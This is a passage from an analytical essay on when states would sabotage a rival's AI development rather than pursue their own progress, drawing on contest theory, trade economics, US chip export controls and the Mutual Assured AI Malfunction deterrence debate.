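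In a more realistic mixture of the two cases, A keeps its output and also competes for a fixed prize, such as control of a market or the right to set technical standards. If sabotage removes only as many units as effort would add, the prize has to be worth about 1,080 units, or six times the combined output, before A prefers sabotage. If sabotage removes 20 units for the same money, a prize of about 220 units is enough. Anyone who claims that the winner of an AI race would gain a great deal is therefore also implying that sabotage is more attractive.

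In other contests, the player with the higher output wins everything, but output depends partly on luck. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, describes a contest in which a player's output is its effort, minus its rival's sabotage, plus a random term. Only the difference between the two outputs affects who wins, so ψ is in effect 1. A unit of sabotage lowers the rival's output by as much as a unit of effort raises the player's own, which puts the players exactly at the threshold. The model therefore determines how much each player puts into effort and sabotage combined, but not how they split it. If each would have put 10 units into effort without sabotage, each might now put 6 into effort and 4 into sabotage. Each player's output, leaving out luck, falls from 10 to 2, and each still has an even chance of winning.

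Beviá and Corchón (2024) observe in *Sabotage* that contests highly responsive to effort may create a strong incentive for sabotage. Greater responsiveness also makes progress more worthwhile, however. Suppose the prize is divided in proportion to the fourth power of output, so that small leads count for much more. Removing 10 units from B now raises A's share by almost 10 percentage points instead of 3, and adding 10 units to A's own output raises it by about 7 points instead of 2. For small changes, the required b/a is still 0.8. Greater responsiveness therefore favours sabotage mainly where something like retaliation or a legal penalty had been deterring it.

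Spanish football provides a rough test. In 1995 the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, whose study Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, found that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Effort and sabotage both rose, as this reasoning suggests. Amegashie's two-stage model gives a different result. In it, players do not sabotage until the prize passes a certain value, and beyond that value a larger prize does not increase their productive effort.

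Evidence from sport gives less support to the idea that leaders are more inclined to sabotage. Balafoutas and colleagues studied 1,422 judo fights around a 2009 rule change that let a fighter commit one defensive foul without penalty. Fouls increased considerably, as expected, but lower-ranked fighters committed more of them and higher-ranked fighters suffered more. This is probably because weaker competitors have a smaller a. A fighter who has no real chance of throwing a champion may still be able to spoil the champion's attack. This difference could outweigh the leader's lower threshold in the proportional contest, which is 0.8 compared with 1.25 for the laggard. If the laggard's effort were half as productive as the leader's and their sabotage equally effective, the laggard would cross its threshold first.

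### More than one rival

With several equal rivals, A compares itself with their average, so its rivalry weight is divided among them. The threshold becomes (n − 1)/ψ, where n is the number of states including A. When k = 1, b/a must exceed 2 with two states, 4 with three and 8 with five for sabotage to pay more than progress. Snidal found the same kind of dilution for refused deals.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, reached a similar conclusion about lobbying without assuming that lobbyists care about relative gains. He called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. A lobbyist who improves its own case gains on every competitor, whereas one who ruins a single competitor's case supplies all the effort but shares the benefit with everyone else still in the contest. Amegashie notes that adding contestants can therefore fail to raise total effort, contrary to a standard result,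 because the newcomers' effort may not make up for the fall in sabotage.

Suppose five states compete for a fixed prize, and each produces 100 units and so gets 20 per cent. If A adds 10 units, its share rises to 21.6 per cent. If it removes 10 from B, its share rises to only 20.4 per cent, and so do the shares of the three bystanders. For small changes the required b/a is 4, compared with 1 for two equal states. The threshold also rises fourfold in the gap formula, but there it rises because A gives B less weight, while in Konrad's argument it rises because the bystanders gain from the sabotage without contributing to it.

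The experimental evidence on this is thin. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite one experiment, by Harbring and Irlenbusch, in which the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage. But each act of sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of all the opponents together, so no opponent got a free ride from an attack on another. Some attacks on AI would also harm every rival at once. If A could disable a chip factory that supplied all four of its rivals, and each lost b units, the threshold at a k of 1 would go back to 2. A would have to be sure that its own chips came from somewhere else.

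The dilution is also weaker when rivals are unequal. If B carries 90 per cent of the weight in A's comparison, the threshold is about 2.2 however many states there are. A winner-takes-all prize has a similar effect. If A expects B to beat everyone else, A can win only by beating B, and money spent harming the others would be wasted. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of three-way shooting contests, where the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at him first.

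Competitors who expect leaders to be sabotaged may avoid looking too good. In three-person experiments by Gürtler and colleagues, players who led at the start of the final round suffered the most sabotage, and the prospect of sabotage made people work less hard earlier on. Hiding the interim scores restored some of that effort. So a threat of sabotage can slow progress even when nobody carries it out. This effect is a large part of what the economist Boris Gershman set out to explain about envy.

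### When envy leads to effort and when to destruction

In *The Two Sides of Envy*, Gershman (2011) observes that an envious person can catch up with a neighbour either by working harder or by spoiling what the neighbour has. In his model, two people (or groups) first invest in their potential output. Each then divides a unit of time between realising that output and disrupting the other's. Their satisfaction depends on their own consumption minus θ times the other's, where θ is between 0 and 1 and plays the same role as ψ. If one person spends a fraction d of the time on disruption, the other keeps 1/(1 + τd) of their own output. The parameter τ measures how effective disruption is, and is low where institutions protect property.

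Gershman finds that the poorer person turns to destruction only if

Y₁/Y₂ < τθ,

where Y₁ is the poorer person's potential output and Y₂ the richer person's. This is the sabotage threshold in another form. Moving a small amount of time from work to destruction costs the poorer person output in proportion to Y₁, so a is Y₁. It destroys output in proportion to τY₂, so b is τY₂. Putting these into b/a > 1/ψ gives Gershman's condition. The match is reassuring, since he was thinking about peasants and consumers rather than states.

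Let θ be 0.5 and τ be 1.5. If the potential outputs are 80 and 100, b/a is 150/80, or just under 1.9, which is below the required 2, so the poorer person keeps working. If they are 60 and 100, b/a is 2.5 and the poorer person spends about 8 per cent of the time on destruction. This reduces the poorer person's output by about 5 units and the richer one's by about 11. The poorer person's satisfaction rises from 10 to about 10.6, a small gain compared with the lost output.

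The richer person anticipates this when investing, and the model has three possible outcomes. In the first, which Gershman calls "keeping up with the Joneses", both satisfy their envy by working harder. In the second, the "fear equilibrium", the richer person holds back just enough to avoid provoking an attack. In the third, holding back that far would mean giving up too much, so the richer person accepts some destruction. The table applies his formulas with θ = 0.5 and σ = 2, where σ governs how quickly extra relative consumption loses its value.

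| Outcome | Poorer side's starting resources as a share of the richer side's, if τ = 1.5 | The same, if τ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete through effort | 16% or more | 53% or more |
| The richer side holds back | 10% to 16% | 33% to 53% |
| Destruction takes place | Below 10% | Below 33% |

A 20 per cent improvement in the technology of destruction more than triples the level of equality needed for peaceful competition. Stronger envy (a higher θ) makes people produce more when they compete through effort, but it makes the richer side produce less in the fear equilibrium.

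If envy is strong enough, both people in the model are happier in the fear equilibrium despite its lower output, because the threat of destruction keeps them out of an exhausting race in which each one's extra effort cancels out the other's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar possibility for states, in which the threat of sabotage makes countries police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. But Gershman's result concerns two people who overwork, and they would have only partly enjoyed the goods they give up. It would not carry over to states that were holding back medical research.

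Gershman's *Envy in the process of development* (2013) adds the supply of opportunities for peaceful investment as a factor. When these are scarce, people who are behind cannot catch up by working, and destruction may be the only way to satisfy their envy. He cites the anthropologist George Foster's work on Tzintzuntzan, a Mexican village where a fairly wealthy peasant refused to lay a cement floor or cut windows in his rooms for fear of being envied. As Mexico's economy grew in the second half of the twentieth century and brought new opportunities to the village, this fear began to fade and villagers started to emulate each other openly.

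States differ from these villagers in ways that affect who attacks whom. Gershman assumes that τθ is below 1, which ensures that the richer side never attacks. If τ were 3 and θ were 0.5, even two equals would have reason to attack each other, and a side with a modest lead might attack too. He also assumes that both sides are equally able to destroy. A poor villager can burn a rich neighbour's barn as easily as the neighbour could burn his, but a country several years behind in AI may lack the skills to break into the leader's data centres. It has less to lose by diverting its engineers from research, but they may also be less effective as saboteurs.

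## When a rival's progress raises or lowers one's own income

The spillover, s, is positive if B's progress makes A richer and negative if it makes A poorer. Most of what economists know about its sign comes from trade in ordinary goods, where s can be positive or negative.

### How progress crosses a border

Cheaper imports are the simplest benefit. If B's factories learn to make batteries for half the price, A's car makers save money on every battery they buy. A can also learn from B's research. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training methods behind its R1 model in January 2025, American engineers could read them for free. A richer B also buys more from A. If A's engineers spend a billion dollars designing a chip, and B's growth raises sales from 500,000 to 800,000, the design cost per chip falls from 2,000 dollars to 1,250.

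The losses come mainly through prices. If B starts to make what A exports, the price of those exports falls. A's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, get worse, and A has to sell more to pay for the same imports. If A's firms had a monopoly and charged well above cost, they also lose those profits. A's own consumers benefit from the lower price, so A as a whole loses mostly on what it used to sell abroad.

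### Samuelson's example

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, showed how large the loss could be. He gave a counterexample to an argument many of his colleagues had used to defend globalisation, that the winners in a country always gain more than the losers lose. He called this argument "dead wrong" as a general law.

In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so Samuelson measures a country's real income as the square root of the product of the amounts of the two goods it consumes.

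Without trade, each country divides its workers evenly between the two goods. Americans have 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so their income is 50. With trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2. Each produces 200 units and trades half to the other, so each consumes 100 units of each good and has an income of 100.

Samuelson then supposes that China gets better at producing one good or the other. The table's last column, which is not Samuelson's, gives s, the change in American income divided by the change in Chinese income.

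| | American income | Chinese income | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before China improves | 100 | 100 | |
| Chinese output per worker in good 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 200 | +1 |
| Chinese output per worker in good 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.8 | 50 | 200 | −0.5 |

When China gets better at making good 2, its own export, Americans get four times as much of it for the same amount of good 1. If China instead gets better at making good 1, its workers become four times as productive in good 1 as in good 2. American workers have the same ratio, so neither country has any reason to trade. American income falls back to 50, even though American workers are as productive as before.

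Samuelson admitted that this case was overdramatic and added a milder one in which both countries at first make a third good. China then doubles its output per worker in that good, and the United States stops making it. Trade grows and Chinese income rises from 52.9 to 84.0, but American income falls by about 21 per cent, from 52.9 to 42.0, so s is about −0.35.

He considered only one size of improvement in good 1, but we can extend his arithmetic to others. China could raise its output per worker in good 1 from 0.05 to 0.2 without affecting Americans, because it would still do better to make good 2 and import good 1. The whole loss to Americans comes between 0.2 and 0.8, as China's strengths become more like theirs. Beyond 0.8, the two countries' strengths diverge again. China becomes the exporter of good 1, and Americans buy it at lower and lower prices until their income returns to 100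 at 3.2.

### Gomory and Baumol's zone of conflict

Samuelson noted that Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who had run research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol had reached similar results for industries with economies of scale. In such industries, newcomers struggle to displace an established producer, so many different divisions of the world's industries between two countries can last. Free trade may lead to one that is best for neither country.

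In *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), Gomory and Baumol argued that a rich country gains when a very poor partner takes over some of its industries, but loses once the partner has taken over too many. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Partner's share of industries | World income | Home country's income | Partner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
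| 10% | 136 | 122 | 14 |
| 25% | 175 | 131 | 44 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 175 | 44 | 131 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both countries gain from the partner's development while its share is below about a quarter. Between about a quarter and three quarters, anything that helps one country hurts the other. The value of s is about +0.3 as the partner's share grows from 10 to 25 per cent, and about −0.55 as it grows from 25 to 50 per cent. An estimate of s from the early years of a partner's development could therefore have the wrong sign for later years.

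### Replies to Samuelson

Jagdish Bhagwati, one of the economists Samuelson had criticised, replied with Arvind Panagariya and T. N. Srinivasan in *The Muddles over Outsourcing* (2004). They accepted that growth abroad can hurt a country by worsening its terms of trade, but distinguished this from outsourcing, which is a form of trade and, like other trade, usually brings gains.

Another reply to Samuelson is that similar countries often trade a great deal. France and Germany sell each other cars because some drivers in each country want the other's cars. In Samuelson's main example, all units of a good are identical, so trade ends when the two countries have the same relative strengths. He acknowledged that his type of model is a poor guide to industries with imperfect competition. He also noted that trade had so far grown relative to world output.

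Chang-Tai Hsieh and Ralph Ossa estimated in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (2016) that Chinese productivity growth between 1995 and 2007 changed real incomes elsewhere very little. Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang simulated Samuelson's case in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014) and found that most countries would gain more if China improved fastest in the industries where it had been weakest. Many other countries share China's existing strengths, so further Chinese progress in those industries would have brought them more competition.

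This evidence makes a large negative s unlikely for trade as a whole. The evidence is weaker for AI, because the studies average over many industries with many producers, while only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and models. Some of those companies earn large profits because they have so few competitors, and Samuelson deliberately left the loss of such profits out of his example.

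### Gaining from a setback without minding the gap

In Samuelson's three-good example, if a disaster returned Chinese industry to its starting point, American income would rise by 26 per cent, from 42.0 to 52.9, without any improvement in American industry. With a rivalry weight of zero, meaning that Americans don't care what China earns, and s at −0.35, sabotage would be more worthwhile than progress if it removed more than about 2.8 units for each unit that progress would add.

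A tariff would not have the same effect. Without trade, American income in this example would be only 33.3, so the United States would lose even more by shutting out Chinese goods. Samuelson warned that a democracy that tries to protect itself from such losses may be "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". His warning concerns protection at home, but his arithmetic implies that a ruthless government would do better to undo China's progress and keep trading.

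China could also pay the United States not to attack. China's progress raises its own income by 31 units and lowers that of the United States by 11, so a payment of 15 would leave both better off than a successful attack would. The United States would have to trust China to keep paying, as with other bargains under anarchy.

### Trade with a possible enemy

Trade can also help a rival arm. Morrow argued that a state can usually respond by spending part of its own gain from trade on defence. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (2022), Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin examined when a state would do better not to trade at all.

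The model has two countries and two periods. The countries are at peace in the first period, but a conflict may break out in the second. Both know the probability of conflict, and neither can change it. Each divides its present income between consumption, saving and arms. If a conflict breaks out, their arms determine how they divide their savings. Trade raises both countries' incomes in the first period, but the smaller country gains more for its size. It also saves a smaller share of its income and spends a larger share on arms, because it has less to lose in a conflict and more to take.

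In a simplified example, A has saved 100 units and B has saved 10. A has 10 units of arms and B has 5, and in a conflict each would take a share of the total savings equal to its share of the arms. Without trade, a conflict would leave A with two thirds of 110, or about 73. With trade, A earns 2 units and B earns 5, of which B saves 2, spends 2 on arms and consumes 1. A conflict would then leave A with ten seventeenths of 112, or about 66.

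A gains 2 units for certain from trade and loses about 7 more if there is a conflict. It should trade if the chance of conflict is 20 per cent but not if it is 40 per cent. Morrow's remedy doesn't help much here. If A spent its whole gain on arms, it would have 12 units against B's 7, and a conflict would leave it with about 71, still less than without trade.

Garfinkel and colleagues find that the larger country refuses to trade only if the gap in size is large enough, and that a higher chance of conflict makes refusal more likely. If the two countries are similar enough in size, both do best to trade despite the risk of conflict. Britain and Germany fit this pattern, since their economies were close in size and their trade nearly doubled between 1900 and 1913, even as Britain prepared for a possible war. At the start of the Cold War, by contrast, the United States restricted trade with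 the much poorer Soviet Union. Garfinkel and colleagues do not claim that their model fully explains either case.

In the model, the United States has no strong reason to stop trading with China altogether, because China's economy is so large. A government might still want to withhold a few goods that a rival can easily put to military use.

Cutting off trade to weaken a rival may also make conflict more likely, because the rival then has less to lose by fighting. This model excludes that possibility by treating the probability of conflict as fixed. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, two countries choose between war and a settlement, and war ends their trade. If the countries produce sufficiently different goods, the gains from trade can keep the peace even when war is only moderately destructive.

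### American chips and Chinese buyers

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term but irregular expansion of the controls.

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
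| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the next administration declined to enforce |
| April to August 2025 | Required licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, then agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
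| December 2025 | Said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | Required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The last rule concerns remote access. A Chinese company could previously rent Nvidia's best chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia,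 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

Chip sales raise s because a growing Chinese AI industry would buy more American chips. The best measured costs of giving up those sales predate the new rule. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell, and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues estimated in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that export controls against Chinese firms had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by about $130 billion in total. That figure covers more than AI chips, and it reflects only the losses investors expected.

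The H20 loss was severe partly because Nvidia had built that chip for a single market. If Nvidia can sell its other chips elsewhere, losing a Chinese buyer costs it much less. American companies that rent chips may even benefit from the loss of Chinese customers. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from 7.72 dollars an hour at the end of October to 7.19 in late November. At the lower price, an American company renting 100,000 chips for a year would save about 460 million dollars. One month's prices are weak evidence, but it is plausible that when chips are scarce, Chinese demand raises both Nvidia's income and the costs of American AI companies. Those higher costs would lower s, and may offset a good part of what chip sales add to it.

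Export controls can change s as well as reveal it. Once the United States stops selling chips to China, it no longer earns anything from this part of China's growth, so it has less to lose if China's AI industry fails. The revenue shares of 2025 would have had the opposite effect by giving the American government a direct financial interest in Chinese purchases.

Chinese substitution could take s below zero. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese buyers who switch to chips from Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, may not come back, and Huawei could later compete with Nvidia abroad. But substitution was still far from complete in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were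 trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules, which suggests that Chinese chips did not yet match Nvidia's in both quality and supply.

The newest rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major models, but according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not release it until 2027. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders. Part of Z.ai's delay came before the rule, from American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.ai has partly made up for its shortage of computing power by redesigning a smaller model, which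 it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

These delays concern how much the United States can slow China, and are little help in estimating s. To estimate s, we need to know what happens to American incomes when a Chinese model arrives six months late.

### Chinese models in American companies

Some American companies would be worse off without Chinese AI models. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China investigated the use of these models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The committees' Republican chairs consider this use dangerous and have little reason to overstate the models' appeal, so their finding that companies choose the models for their low cost, flexibility and competitive performance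 is fairly credible.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least 5,000 dollars to run, and that neither company had paid the developers anything. Importing technology without paying its developers is about as favourable as terms of trade can get, and it raises s.

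But American developers lose customers, which pushes s down. Suppose an American firm buys 100 units of AI from an American developer at 10 dollars each, and each unit costs the developer 4 dollars to provide. The developer earns a 600 dollar profit. The firm then switches to a Chinese model that costs 5 dollars a unit to run.

| | Customer's gain | Developer's loss | Change in American income |
|---|---|---|---|
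| Chinese model costs 5 dollars to run | 500 | 600 | −100 |
| Chinese model costs 3 dollars to run | 700 | 600 | +100 |
| It costs 5 dollars, and the firm finds 100 more uses worth 7 dollars each | 700 | 600 | +100 |

The customer gains in every case, but the country may not. To judge which case is closest to the truth, we would need to know what both countries' models cost to run and how much new use cheap models make possible. We can't work out either from Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day, and spending figures don't help much because the models are free to download.

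A rival's progress is more likely to lower a country's income when the country's companies sell to foreign customers. When a Brazilian company switches from an American model to a Chinese one, the American developer loses its profit and no American customer saves anything. This loss matters little if American developers earn most of their profits at home, but if they come to depend on sales abroad, it could exceed what American customers such as Airbnb and DoorDash save by switching.

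The benefits to American users may also shrink. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. The committee compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a five-billion-dollar programme to remove. The comparison is imperfect because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded even if Beijing restricts access, and depends on China mainly for the next version.

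A rival's progress may also lead to losses from crime. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and users can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. If criminals use such models against American banks, the losses lower s even though China's government and companies gain nothing from them. The committee gives no estimate of these losses for the United States.

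The evidence therefore does not show whether s is positive or negative for Chinese AI, and even a small error in s matters. With a rivalry weight of 0.5, sabotage must remove 2.5 units for each unit that progress would add in order to pay if s is +0.1, but only about 1.7 if s is −0.1.

Whether a rival's progress raises or lowers one's own income is easier to judge from China's side. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, so American progress gives them better material to learn from. If the leading American laboratories stalled, Chinese developers would lose some of that help, although they might win customers. Better safeguards against distillation protect American companies' work, but they also leave China with less to lose from damaging it.

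## Whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance

A state may lose some export income when a rival's AI improves, but it would lose far more if the rival could then dictate terms to it by force. Some researchers expect that the leader in AI will be able to do that. If they are right, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to sabotage its rival's AI, however much it earns from the rival's progress.

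### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to reach superintelligence alone, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The argument has four premises:

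1. A state that had superintelligence before anyone else could turn its lead into a monopoly of power.
2. Its rivals would see this coming.
3. They could disable the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks.
4. Knowing this, the state would not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to make the standoff safer. States would tell each other which projects they will not tolerate, escalate in steps, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a proposal. It seems to be some of each, because large data centres are already easy targets, but states would have to choose to keep them that way.

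### Could a lead become a monopoly of power?

The first premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a strict definition, under which the holder must be able to stay dominant indefinitely. A state six months ahead might be able to win any war this year but not next year. Its lead would be decisive only if it used those months to stop everyone else from catching up, perhaps by attacking them.

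Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in AI could be enough for military dominance. His example, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, thanks to somewhat better sensors, munitions and aircraft. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while China and Russia could use theirs even if they were losing a conventional war.

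Patell and Guest, who cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani among others, therefore think a decisive advantage would require a state to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to something short of disaster. That standard is very demanding. If a rival had 300 warheads, an attacker that could destroy most of them on the ground or at sea and intercept most of the rest might still not meet it.

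| Chance that any one warhead gets through | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker that stopped 99.9 per cent of the warheads would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. The table assumes each warhead's fate is independent of the others. An attack on the rival's command system might stop all of them or none, but the attacker would be risking its cities on an operation it had never tried against a real opponent.

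AI might eventually make such an attack more feasible. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Sensors that would otherwise have arrived in about 2130 would then exist by 2040, and missile submarines might no longer be able to hide. But the rival could respond with more warheads or better-protected launchers, and Wildeford and Delaney expect that nuclear powers could harden their systems enough to keep a credible second strike.

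*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that the leader's ability to keep inventing superweapons faster than others can matters more than any particular weapon. This makes the first premise harder to dismiss, since a defence against one weapon may be useless against the next. But the leader would still have to build and deploy each invention. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy strategic victory, because armies adapt to each other.

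AI might also spread military power instead of concentrating it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. In the second case, the leader would gain no monopoly, and rivals would have less reason to stop the leader.

The evidence suggests that complete domination of a nuclear power is unlikely for now. A smaller advantage could still alarm rivals, because, as Fearon showed, a declining state fears the bargains it will have to accept later. If China's leaders believed that only half their missiles would survive an American attack, they might concede more in a dispute, even if neither side expected to fire anything.

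### How much is a lead of a few months worth?

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A commenter defending MAIM under their article pointed out that a fixed gap in time can become a larger gap in capability if development speeds up.

Development may already be speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024, reaching about an hour.

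If a follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, the leader's time horizon is 2^(delay / doubling time) times as long as the follower's. The first column of ratios uses METR's doubling time of seven months, and the others assume progress twice and four times as fast.

| Follower's delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 1.75 months |
|---|---|---|---|
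| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 11 | 116 |

If the length of software tasks that AI models can handle doubles every seven months, a leader with a six-month head start has models that can handle tasks almost twice as long as its rival's can. If progress became four times as fast, the same head start would let the leader's models handle tasks more than ten times as long. Nobody knows how to convert these ratios into military power, and a tenfold advantage in software tasks would not make an army ten times as strong. But as progress sped up, a rival could have more and more reason to worry even if the estimated gap in months stayed constant.

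Open-weight models give some idea of how long a lead lasts. In December 2026 the best of them, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best public models. So a capability that only the leader has today will probably be available for anyone to download within a year. This comparison somewhat understates the lead, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. The lead may also grow if the newest American chip rule slows Chinese developers as much as they fear.

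A short lead is less useful if weapons take a long time to build. Suppose the leader's AI designs a weapon that takes two years to produce, and the follower has equally good AI six months later. The follower then has eighteen months to find a countermeasure before the weapon is ready. It doesn't have that time if the weapon is software that the leader can use the day it is finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja are mainly worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. The first country to start such a recursion might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. They quote Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

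But faster research doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. If AI doubles the pace of research in both countries, the follower may stay the same number of months behind or narrow the gap. The gap in months grows only if the leader gets more help from its AI than the follower gets from its own. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing leads. Rapid growth in time horizons therefore suggests that a lead could become large quickly, but not that it would last.

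### Would rivals see it coming?

The second premise matters because a state cannot sabotage a breakthrough in time if it doesn't know about it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to expect that states will often misjudge each other's progress:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. American officials and developers were surprised in January 2025 by how much DeepSeek had achieved with R1 at relatively low cost.
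- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once.
- Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it may itself cause a crisis.

A state can err by missing a real threat or by attacking a harmless project. The second error could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 of every 100 large projects in B are bids for dominance, and A's analysts correctly identify 90 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones. They will flag about 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of their alarms will be false. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects wrongly flagged from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, only about one alarm in six will be false.

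Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility into a rival's progress is dangerous, but say it is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly why they want inspections. Their reply is a fair defence of their proposals, but not of the premise that deterrence is stable, because a state that often misjudges its rival's progress will not have stable deterrence.

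Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would be a clear enough line for sabotage, because a huge number of AI systems would be doing research by themselves. David Abecassis, a critic, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If automation is gradual, however, a laboratory may go from AI doing a quarter of the research to AI doing nearly all of it without outsiders being able to say when a recursion began. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", because each step is too small to justify an attack.

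### How long would the damage last?

Hendrycks and Khoja's third premise is better supported. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and chip supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that developers would rather spend on better models.

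Wildeford and Delaney object that destroyed data centres can be replaced and that developers can move a training run elsewhere. They also expect training to become less dependent on any one site. After an attack, the staff would still know most of what they had learned, so the second attempt might go faster than the first.

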